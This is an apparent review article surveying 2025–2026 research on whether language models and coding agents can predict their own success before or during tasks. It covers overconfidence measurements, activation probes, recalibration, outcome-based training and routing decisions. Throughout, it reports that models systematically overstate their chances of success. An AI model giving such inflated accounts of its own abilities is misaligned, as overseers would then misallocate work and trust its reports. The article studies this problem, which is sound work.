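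Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still ranked the tasks better than chance. Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with human forecasters, but they cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The language models in that experiment had similar AUROCs and ranked the questions about as well as people did, or better.

The researchers also ordered the models in each family by general capability, measured by the average score on four benchmarks. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no less overconfident and no better at ranking tasks. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC seemed to rise from a low starting point. Most Claude models still ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

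In a second experiment, with longer tasks, agents tried to fix 499 software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using up to 70 tool calls (commands or scripts run on a computer) for each. The agent estimated its chance of fixing the issue after every call and again after submitting its solution. The researchers told the agent in its prompt that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates rather than its success, and that some tasks might be impossible. The first estimate came after the first tool call, so it was not strictly a pre-task estimate, but an agent learns little from one call on a task that can take dozens.

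Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. All were overconfident at the start. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, on average, as it worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it performed worst of the ten on the tasks. Models that reasoned at length before each step predicted their success no better than the others, and some did so less accurately.

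In four of the ten cases, all of them OpenAI models, the final estimate ranked the tasks significantly better than the first. The Sonnet models' rankings improved over the early steps, then became worse than they were at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first set those tasks apart, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, until the gap closed.

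### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made at different points in the same task. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code in four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model forecast the result. Before the attempt, the forecaster could read the code and its history as well as the task description, but could not change or run anything. After the attempt, it reviewed the proposed change. In a further condition, it was told to look for bugs first.

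GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

| Model | Forecast | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 35 points | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After | 39 points | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 26 points | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 37 points | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| | After | 34 points | 0.55 | 0.36 |
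| | After, looking for bugs | 20 points | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 77 points | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 55 points | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 40 points | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The paper's most striking comparison, between a predicted success rate of 77% and an actual rate of 22%, comes from Gemini's reviews of finished work. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another. None of the forecasts in the table were very useful as probabilities. Forecasting each model's average success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.20 for Claude and 0.17 for Gemini, all better than any score the models achieved.

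A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped. Before the work began, all three models put the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished work did, even though the reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's interval before the work starts at 0.49, so the experiment can't rule out that its forecasts were no better than chance. The forecasts were also less accurate about the overall success rate for Gemini and Claude, which both overestimated their success by more before the work than after it.

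Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, noting that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and estimated 82%, but the change failed. However, the small difference in AUROC means that seeing the code must also have helped or made no difference in many cases.

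The researchers also showed the forecaster unfinished work, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Confidence fell on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much on tasks that later succeeded as on those that failed. By the last checkpoint, Claude's average forecast was 17%, below its true success rate, and its AUROC was 0.52. A manager who used these drops in confidence to stop failing tasks would have stopped tasks that were going to succeed almost as often.

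Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in Claude models, whose confidence rose as they worked. The experiments differed in their models, their tasks and who made the forecast. In one, the working agent reported on its own progress, while in the other, a separate agent read a record that stopped partway, and an unfinished record may look like a failing one. A trend in an agent's confidence during a task is hard to interpret until someone varies these conditions one at a time.

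Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points but raised the cost per task from 23 to 52 cents. For GPT, it lowered forecasts by about the same amount whether or not the solution worked. A correction based on past outcomes can do the same more cheaply. When Kaddour and colleagues applied one such correction, Platt scaling, to GPT's ordinary reviews, the calibration error dropped to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug search. An error that low on 100 tasks probably means that they fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks, so the error would probably be larger on new ones. For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered forecasts more on solutions that failed, which suggests that it found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. The search needs a finished solution to examine, so it can't help a manager decide whether to assign a task.

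### Terminal tasks with 32 attempts each

A single attempt shows little about whether a forecast was right, so Suvarna and colleagues ran each model 32 times on every task to get an observed success rate to compare with each forecast. The tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository, required the agent to use a computer's command line. The forecaster saw only the instructions, and the researchers averaged five forecasts per task.

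They tested one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, on 100 tasks from the benchmark TBLite and 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the average forecast next to the actual success rate. Its last column is the Brier score for always forecasting the model's own average.

| Model | TBLite: forecast / actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast / actual | Brier score, TBLite | Constant forecast, TBLite |
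|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | 77% / 62% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | 56% / 32% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | 63% / 22% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Overconfidence ranged from 13 to 38 points on TBLite and from 15 to 41 on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, and the forecasts fell only 2 or 3 points less than the success rates did. The models evidently recognized that the tasks were harder, and their main error was that their forecasts were too high on both benchmarks.

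Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from all its forecasts would bring the Brier scores on TBLite to about 0.19 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.26 for Qwen3.5-9B. Only GLM-5.2 would then beat the constant forecast, and only narrowly. The forecasts may still have ranked the tasks usefully, but Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC.

A model's chance of success also depends on the software that connects it to the computer, and the prompt didn't describe that software. In a separate comparison on TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B earned 43% of the available score with one such program and 25% with another. Even perfect information about its own skills would not have let a model predict that difference from the instructions alone.

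### Problems the model chose for itself

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks in August 2026. After the researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false answer, 87 remained.

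The forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine (10.3%), each with a computer-checked proof. Its Brier score was 0.35, compared with 0.09 for a constant forecast of 10.3%. The forecasts still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). With so few successes, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for AUROC at roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Some of the solved problems also shared a method of proof, which makes them weaker evidence than nine independent successes.

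The gap of more than 50 points arises partly because the model chose the problems itself. Anyone who searches a large field for problems they can probably solve will collect many whose difficulty they have underestimated, even if their judgement is sound on average. The study therefore shows what happens when an agent chooses its own problems, as some research agents now do, but not how the model would rate problems that someone else picked. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way to simplify a problem for a full proof. The one conjecture it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

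Forecasts are also informative on ordinary test problems. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate each problem before solving it and told them not to calculate anything. The models were more accurate on problems they had rated higher. However, they did not consistently reason for longer on problems they had rated low.

### Whether stronger models predict better

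It is unclear whether models get better at predicting their own success as their general ability improves. The trend in the Claude family offers some evidence that they do, but the Llama and GPT results do not. Size alone does not seem to help. Yang and colleagues asked models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They scored the choices with macro F1, which is 1 when the model keeps exactly the problems it can solve. On mathematics, four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 0.49 and 0.53 before any special training. The larger of two OLMo2 models scored 0.67, lower than the smaller model's 0.74.

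GLM-5.2 looks like a counterexample, since it has far more parameters than the two small models and was the least overconfident of the three on terminal tasks. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a model that succeeds 73% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 27 points, whereas one that succeeds 42% of the time can be overconfident by up to 58. Overconfidence on a fixed set of tasks will therefore tend to shrink as models improve at those tasks, even if they get no better at predicting their own success, and it can return to its earlier level when users give them harder tasks. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks on which it succeeds about half the time.

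A model can also become more accurate while getting worse at judging what it knows. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but makes slightly more false factual claims. This can happen if a model answers more questions instead of declining them, and so gets more right and more wrong.

None of these forecasting experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or later models. Related studies measured recent models' confidence in answers they had already given, and the results differed by developer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%, while Claude Fable 5's confidence roughly matched its accuracy unless the evidence it needed was buried. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could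 identify who had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 17% of the time with an average confidence of 15%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%.

The newest models are not always overconfident, at least once they have an answer to judge. The Opus 5.5 result shows that a model can give itself a low chance of success on a task it usually fails. But Opus 4.5, from the same family, gave itself an average chance of 64% on coding tasks and solved only 27% of them.

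### Why the forecasts run high

This overconfidence may come from the training that developers give a model after its initial training, to make it more helpful to people. A willing, confident tone could carry over into the model's estimates. Gemini's near-constant 99% looks more like a habit of speech than an assessment of 100 different tasks. But a survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), lists the effect of this later training among the open questions about how models monitor themselves.

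*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to forecast how long each of 222 tasks would take them. 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long, as were 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's. This is evidence against a general habit of optimism, which would lead agents to expect to finish early. The models may have learned about durations from accounts of human work, which is slower. Such accounts also tend to describe jobs that somebody finished, so they could explain why models overestimate both how long a task will take and how likely they are to complete it.

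Favoritism toward their own work does not fully explain models' overconfidence either. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's solutions to 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions. Asking a model the same questions before and after the later stages of its training would test the training explanation directly. If the training caused the overconfidence, the model's forecasts would rise more than its success rate.

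Another explanation is that the models lack the information they need to forecast accurately. A model's training data describes countless bugs and repairs but has few records of how often the model itself fixes bugs with particular tools and a limited number of steps. The model also can't know how the researchers chose the tasks. Benchmark designers favour tasks that current models fail, so a forecast that would be reasonable for an average bug is too high for one from SWE-bench Pro. On this account, models should be underconfident on sets of unusually easy tasks, whereas a model that training had made overconfident would overestimate its chances there too.

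Barkan and colleagues tested whether a record of past results would correct models' forecasts, using an experiment in which models accepted or declined paid contracts. Some models became less overconfident after being told they had failed. But all of them continued to predict success too often, even after a run of failures, so missing information can't be the whole explanation for their overconfidence.

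Another possibility is that a model rates the task instead of itself. A forecast of 80% might mean that the job looks routine for any competent programmer. One example from Suvarna and colleagues fits this well. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave an 88% chance of success on a task involving a server that checks login tokens, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Averages from the same study are consistent with this. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The training raised its success rate on TBLite from 42% to 55%, but its average forecast fell slightly, from 80% to 77%. The forecasts became more accurate mostly because the model got better at the tasks. One exception was a task that involved registering a machine-learning model, where Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and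 succeeded 29 times. Qwen's low forecast may have reflected its own limits, or only how hard the task looked.

To separate a model's knowledge of itself from its ability to recognize hard tasks, researchers can ask different models about the same agent. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off* (2026) compares gpt-oss-120b's forecasts of its own success on mathematics problems with forecasts of gpt-oss-120b's success made by Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B. If the other two models rank the problems by gpt-oss-120b's likely success as well as it does, its forecasts contain no special knowledge of itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes a similar separation for estimates made during a task, because an agent can earn a good pooled score merely by noticing that a task is hard or that it has already taken many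 steps.

Another way to test this is to change the wording of the question. In an early part of their study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take either "you", a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional. Claude Fable 5's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. Both models' estimates for themselves were only slightly shorter than those for other frontier agents. The models clearly distinguish AI systems from people, but these answers don't show that they can tell their own abilities from those of a similar model.

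The difference matters to a manager choosing among several agents. A manager deciding which of twenty bugs to give to one agent only needs forecasts that track difficulty, and even a modest AUROC can still prevent some wasted runs. But choosing which of two agents should get a particular bug requires forecasts that reflect what each agent can do. If both agents rate the task by its general appearance, they will give similar numbers, as GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B did for the login server, and the manager would do better to look up how each has performed on similar bugs.

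## Reading or training success predictions in language models

A manager can estimate whether an agent will fix a bug from its track record on similar bugs. Researchers have built several forecasting methods on such records. Some train a small classifier on the model's internal activity, some train the model to give more accurate estimates of its chance of success, and others build a separate predictor that doesn't query the model.

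### Correcting the numbers a model states

The simplest way to use an agent's record of past forecasts and outcomes is to recalibrate its new forecasts. If the agent has completed half of the tasks it gave an 80% chance of success, a program can replace 80% with 50%. Platt scaling and isotonic regression do this across the whole range of forecasts, and they need no other data.

A model trained to judge correctness on one kind of question can be adapted to another with little data. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2025) trained a language model on exam questions to judge whether other models' answers were right, then tested it on trivia questions. After they recalibrated it on 5% of the trivia data (about 700 questions), it was as accurate and as well calibrated as a predictor trained on trivia. However, it judged finished answers, so the result is only indirect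 evidence about predictions made before attempting a task.

A correction can also carry over to harder tasks if the bias stays the same, as it nearly did between the two sets of terminal tasks that Suvarna and colleagues used.

Recalibration can't add information about which tasks a model will complete, though. The best correction would turn Gemini 3 Pro's near-constant 99% confidence on coding tasks into a near-constant 22%, which would help a manager plan a budget but not decide which of two bugs to give the model.

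### Probes on a model's activations

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns one of these lists into a forecast. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and coding problems in four steps:

1. They had the model answer each training problem and recorded whether it succeeded.
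2. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.
3. They fitted one weight to each number in the list, so that the resulting probabilities came as close as possible to the recorded outcomes.
4. They used separate problems to choose which layer and position to read and to apply Platt scaling, then tested the probe once on new problems.

If h is the list of activations and w the list of weights, the forecast before Platt scaling is

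P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

The researchers compared the probes with two baselines that use only the text of the problem. One uses the number of words, and the other uses which words appear, giving more weight to those that are rare in other problems. The table shows AUROC on mathematics, averaged over three test sets. Except in the second row, success means that the most common of five answers was correct.

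| Model | Success rate | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, single answer | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

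The probe beat word frequencies in every row, but counting words worked better than both in the second row. The probe's lead over word frequencies was sometimes small on coding problems, as with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, where the probe reached 0.91 and word frequencies reached 0.86.

The linear probes got worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, and averaged 0.64 across three test sets at the high setting. A small neural network recovered much of the loss (0.76), so some of the information the linear probes missed was still there. The figures for the high setting are also uncertain, because a third of the average comes from the AIME 2025 competition, which has only 30 problems, and the model failed only two of them.

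Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared what is hard for the model with what is hard for people, using about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes predicted human difficulty more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the probes' estimates of the model's success were a better guide to its failures than the human difficulty scores.

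As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, difficulty for the model matched difficulty for people less closely. The correlation between the probe's forecasts and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it reliably solved them. Managers may therefore misjudge an agent's chances if they go by how hard the job would be for a human colleague or how long the agent thinks.

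The probes saved money when used to send each problem to one of five options: two small models, or GPT-OSS-20B at one of its three settings. Each option had its own probe, and the program chose the option with the highest p − λc, where p is the probe's forecast, c is the expected cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the most expensive option's 92% accuracy at 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched that option's 93% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75, about a third less (the paper gives 37%).

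On a third benchmark, GSM8K, one small model was as accurate as the most expensive option and cost $0.34 instead of $2.40. Always using the small model would have saved as much without forecasting success on individual problems. The researchers also tried many values of λ to find these savings, but a user has to pick one in advance.

### What a probe reveals about self-knowledge

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about success, but the model may not use that information. The information may also be about the problem rather than the model, since activations at the end of a prompt summarize the problem, and a problem's topic and difficulty help predict whether any model will solve it. Probes predict success better than human difficulty scores do, but they may do so by detecting which problems are hard for language models in general.

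A better test is to predict one model's success from another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of similar size. On complete test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. But the models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a sign that one model would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

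The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other model's activations did, by about 5%, in all nine comparisons. In mathematics they still had no advantage. This test puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any sign in them that the other model will succeed is now misleading when predicting the first model's success. The same disadvantage produced no gap in mathematics, so the factual result is probably real. It is also plausible, since it is hard to tell from a question whether a particular model has memorized the answer.

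### Training an agent on how its tasks end

A probe leaves the model unchanged. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP, describes a way to train an agent to state better numbers itself. At every step, the agent outputs an action and a confidence c, which should match the chance that the whole task will eventually succeed:

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

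Y is the outcome, 1 or 0, and the history hₜ contains the prompt, the agent's earlier actions and the results it has seen. Earlier methods scored confidence against whether the current answer or step was correct. In a long task, more than one next step may be acceptable, so Hathidara used the final outcome as the label for every step.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces whatever did better than the group's average. Each confidence earns a reward based on the Brier score:

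r = 1 − (c − Y)²

An agent with a true 20% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.84 if it states 20%, but 0.35 if it states 90%. The full signal for a step is (Y − average Y) + (r − average r), so the agent learns to complete tasks and to forecast at the same time. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, with extra terms that affect how widely the stated probabilities spread.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of household chores carried out through text. Training ran for 120 rounds, each with four tasks and six attempts per task, or 2,880 attempts in all.

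### Scores inflated by easy tasks and late steps

To judge whether such training worked, one has to know whether a good AUROC comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones or from telling which attempts at the same task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. If a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance, it ranks 81 of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90. But within each task its AUROC is only 0.50, because it can't tell which attempts will fail.

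Late steps can inflate the score in a similar way. Suppose a successful attempt takes two steps, a failed attempt at the same task takes six, and each step's score depends only on its position, with earlier steps scoring higher. Pairing each step of the successful attempt with each step of the failed one gives 12 pairs. The successful attempt's step comes earlier in nine pairs, at the same position in two and later in one. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (9 + 1) / 12 = 0.83, although the score uses only the step number. If one compares only steps at the same position, every pair is a tie and the AUROC drops to 0.50.

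Both effects were large in Hathidara's data. Over all steps in ALFWorld, position alone had an AUROC of 0.82 on the untrained agent's runs, higher than the agent's stated confidence (0.74). He therefore reported several versions of AUROC:

| Which estimates are compared | Untrained | After training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
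| Task averages, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The training mainly helped the agent recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. It didn't measurably help the agent tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, but few tasks had both outcomes, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

The first row is the closest to a pre-task estimate, because the agent outputs that number after choosing an action but before seeing any result. When Hathidara removed the randomness from the untrained agent's output, the agent output exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks he checked. After training, the first number carried some information about whether the agent would succeed.

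It is less clear that the training would help someone choose tasks. Among the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, the agent succeeded on 36% before training and 35% to 36% after it. Once it had seen its first results, the untrained agent could already sort tasks about as well as the trained one.

Training reduced calibration error over all steps from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, but mostly because the agents learned that success was rare. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, and constant forecasts of their average success rates would have given the same range. In the first three steps, the agents did slightly better than constant forecasts.

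Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. The agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26%, and in a paired comparison it got better at predicting, in the first few steps, which attempts at the same task would succeed. But its AUROC for these predictions was only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, and an agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format reached 0.52. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, fewer than 2% of live attempts succeeded, too few to judge the forecasts.

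These tests used new tasks from the same environment the agent was trained in, and each environment needed its own training. Hathidara did not test whether an agent trained on household chores could forecast its success in a text adventure. So an engineering manager couldn't assume that an agent trained on one company's bugs would accurately forecast its success on another's.

### What difficulty means for a pre-task estimate

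The problem with pooled scores is widespread. In two of the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to calculate the usual AUROC matched attempts at different tasks. When the researchers compared only attempts at the same task, several programs designed to warn that a run is failing had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run.

Probes had the same weakness. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on two small models playing a text-based crafting game predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86 after a single round. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that such early results reflect task difficulty. Their own probes on coding agents had an average AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, when comparing attempts at the same task, though the code repository an agent was working in could be identified almost perfectly from the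 activations.

Before assigning a task, a manager needs to know how difficult it is. Two identical attempts at a bug have the same chance of success before either begins, so no pre-task estimate could distinguish them. Difficulty is a confound only if someone uses the score as evidence that a program can detect when a run is going wrong.

Tasks also differ consistently in difficulty, which makes success more predictable. In one dataset, two models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. On about 60% of the tasks, a model's ten attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The two models' success rates across tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so either model's results predicted the other's well.

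The researchers replayed these runs to see how useful such a record would be. With a budget of 2 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), an agent that took the tasks in turn solved 53. An agent that started with the tasks that looked likely to yield the most successes per token, based on the other model's success rate and its own average token use, solved 167. With perfect knowledge of its own success rates, it would have solved 173. The token-use figures came from completed runs, which a manager wouldn't have for new tasks.

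### Predictors that never consult the agent

If nobody has attempted a task, an outside predictor has to work from the task's description and from results on other tasks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, which test designers use to rate students and exam questions on one scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent's ability is the sum of a score for the model and a score for its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one point higher. For a new task, the researchers predicted difficulty from features such as a language model's rating of how much specialist knowledge the task needs.

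On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predictor's AUROC was 0.84. Forecasting each agent's average success rate for every task gave 0.72, so part of the predictor's score came from differences in the agents' overall strength. The predictor used the reference solution and the tests, which don't exist for a bug that nobody has fixed. With only the problem statement, its AUROC was 0.79. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it scored 0.72 with only the problem statement, compared with 0.66 using the agents' average success rates. Kaddour and colleagues' scores on the same benchmark each describe one agent, so they can't be compared with these.

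Ge and colleagues also trained the predictor on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth. The best version reached 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, a benchmark for making programs faster. The method can't rate an agent whose model or scaffold is missing from the record, so it can't rate a newly released model until someone has tested that model.

A model's performance on one task can be a poor guide to its performance on a similar-looking one. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four models 316 tasks from 31 datasets. Each task was to predict one column of a table from the others, for example whether a patient has diabetes. The researchers measured success by how well each model's predictions ranked the rows, then looked for ways to forecast that success without knowing the right answers.

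For GPT-4o-mini, the choice of dataset explained only 19% of the variation in success. A model could do very well on one column of a table and worse than chance on another. Part of the reason is that some columns were hard for any method to predict. When the researchers measured the model's performance relative to a conventional program trained on the answers, the dataset explained 53% of the variation.

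Asking a model to rate its own skill at a task was somewhat informative for GPT-4o but uninformative for the smaller models. A better method was to run the model on rows without answers and measure how much its predictions varied. For GPT-4o, this spread explained 60% of the variation in success across the 31 original tasks. A model that gives every patient nearly the same risk evidently can't tell them apart. The tasks where GPT-4o-mini's predictions varied most had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks, though a large spread did not guarantee success.

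Measuring the spread requires a trial run. This takes little compute for rows in a table, but a coding agent would have to do much of the job first. The table compares the methods that don't need a trial run.

| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Past forecasts and outcomes | The agent's stated forecasts | Works while the bias stays the same |
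| Probe | About 500 to 6,000 graded problems in Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests | The model's activations | Can carry over between factual subjects; untested from mathematics to code |
| Outcome training | Thousands of graded attempts | The ability to retrain the model | New tasks in the same environment only |
| Outside predictor | Results of many agents on many tasks | None | Somewhat weaker on new benchmarks; can't rate new models |

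In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia, and the probes then predicted success on other kinds of factual question better than the models' stated confidence did. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the same approach was much weaker on mathematics. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its activations or retrain it in this way, so it has to rely on recalibration and outside predictors.

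### Self-knowledge and the track record

An agent's own estimate is useful alongside its track record only if the agent has information about itself that the record lacks. Most experiments have found little sign of such information, although they used questions rather than long tasks.

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. Neither model clearly beat that baseline, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Llama predicts its own success better than Qwen does.

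*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a clearer result, though about how often models behave in certain ways rather than whether they complete tasks. When models received their own measured history, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same histories. The models did no better with their own history than with another model's. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for models that predict themselves.

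However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. Later researchers found that models generally predict similar models better, which may explain the result, since a model is most similar to itself. If so, a model similar to the agent would predict the agent's behaviour nearly as well as the agent does.

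In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Their choices correlated only modestly with what they knew (0.32 at best). Some of that correlation could come from clues such as the length of the question, but several models' choices still tracked their knowledge after some of these clues were controlled for. The experiment had no outside observer making the same choices, so it can't show whether the remaining correlation came from information only the models had.

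Ashuach and colleagues' result on factual questions is the best evidence for private information. It suggests that an agent's own estimate could add to another model's when success depends on remembering facts. Coding tasks often depend on remembering how a particular library works. In Kaddour and colleagues' dark-mode example, another model could also have doubted whether the agent remembered the name of the setting, but only the agent's own model could have had any sign of whether it did.

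## From prediction to declining, asking or handing over

An agent with a 40% chance of fixing a bug can try, decline, ask for information it lacks, or hand the bug to a stronger agent or a person. The best choice depends on the chance of success and on what success and failure are worth.

### When an attempt is worthwhile

An agent deciding whether to attempt a task can use the same threshold as a supervisor deciding whether to assign it. If success brings a gain of G and failure a loss of L, an attempt with probability p of success is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. If declining has a value of zero, the attempt is worthwhile only when p exceeds L / (G + L).

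The threshold is higher when the agent can hand the task to a helper, because declining then has value. If handing the task over is worth V on average, after paying for the helper's time, the agent should attempt the task only if p exceeds (L + V) / (G + L). With G and L both equal to 1, the threshold is 50% when V is 0 and 70% when V is 0.4.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies this reasoning to a language model that can pass work to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will eventually succeed, and hands the task over when doing so has the higher expected value. The mathematical guarantee on the method's performance depends on the calibration of these estimates, and the method failed in simulations when they were badly calibrated.

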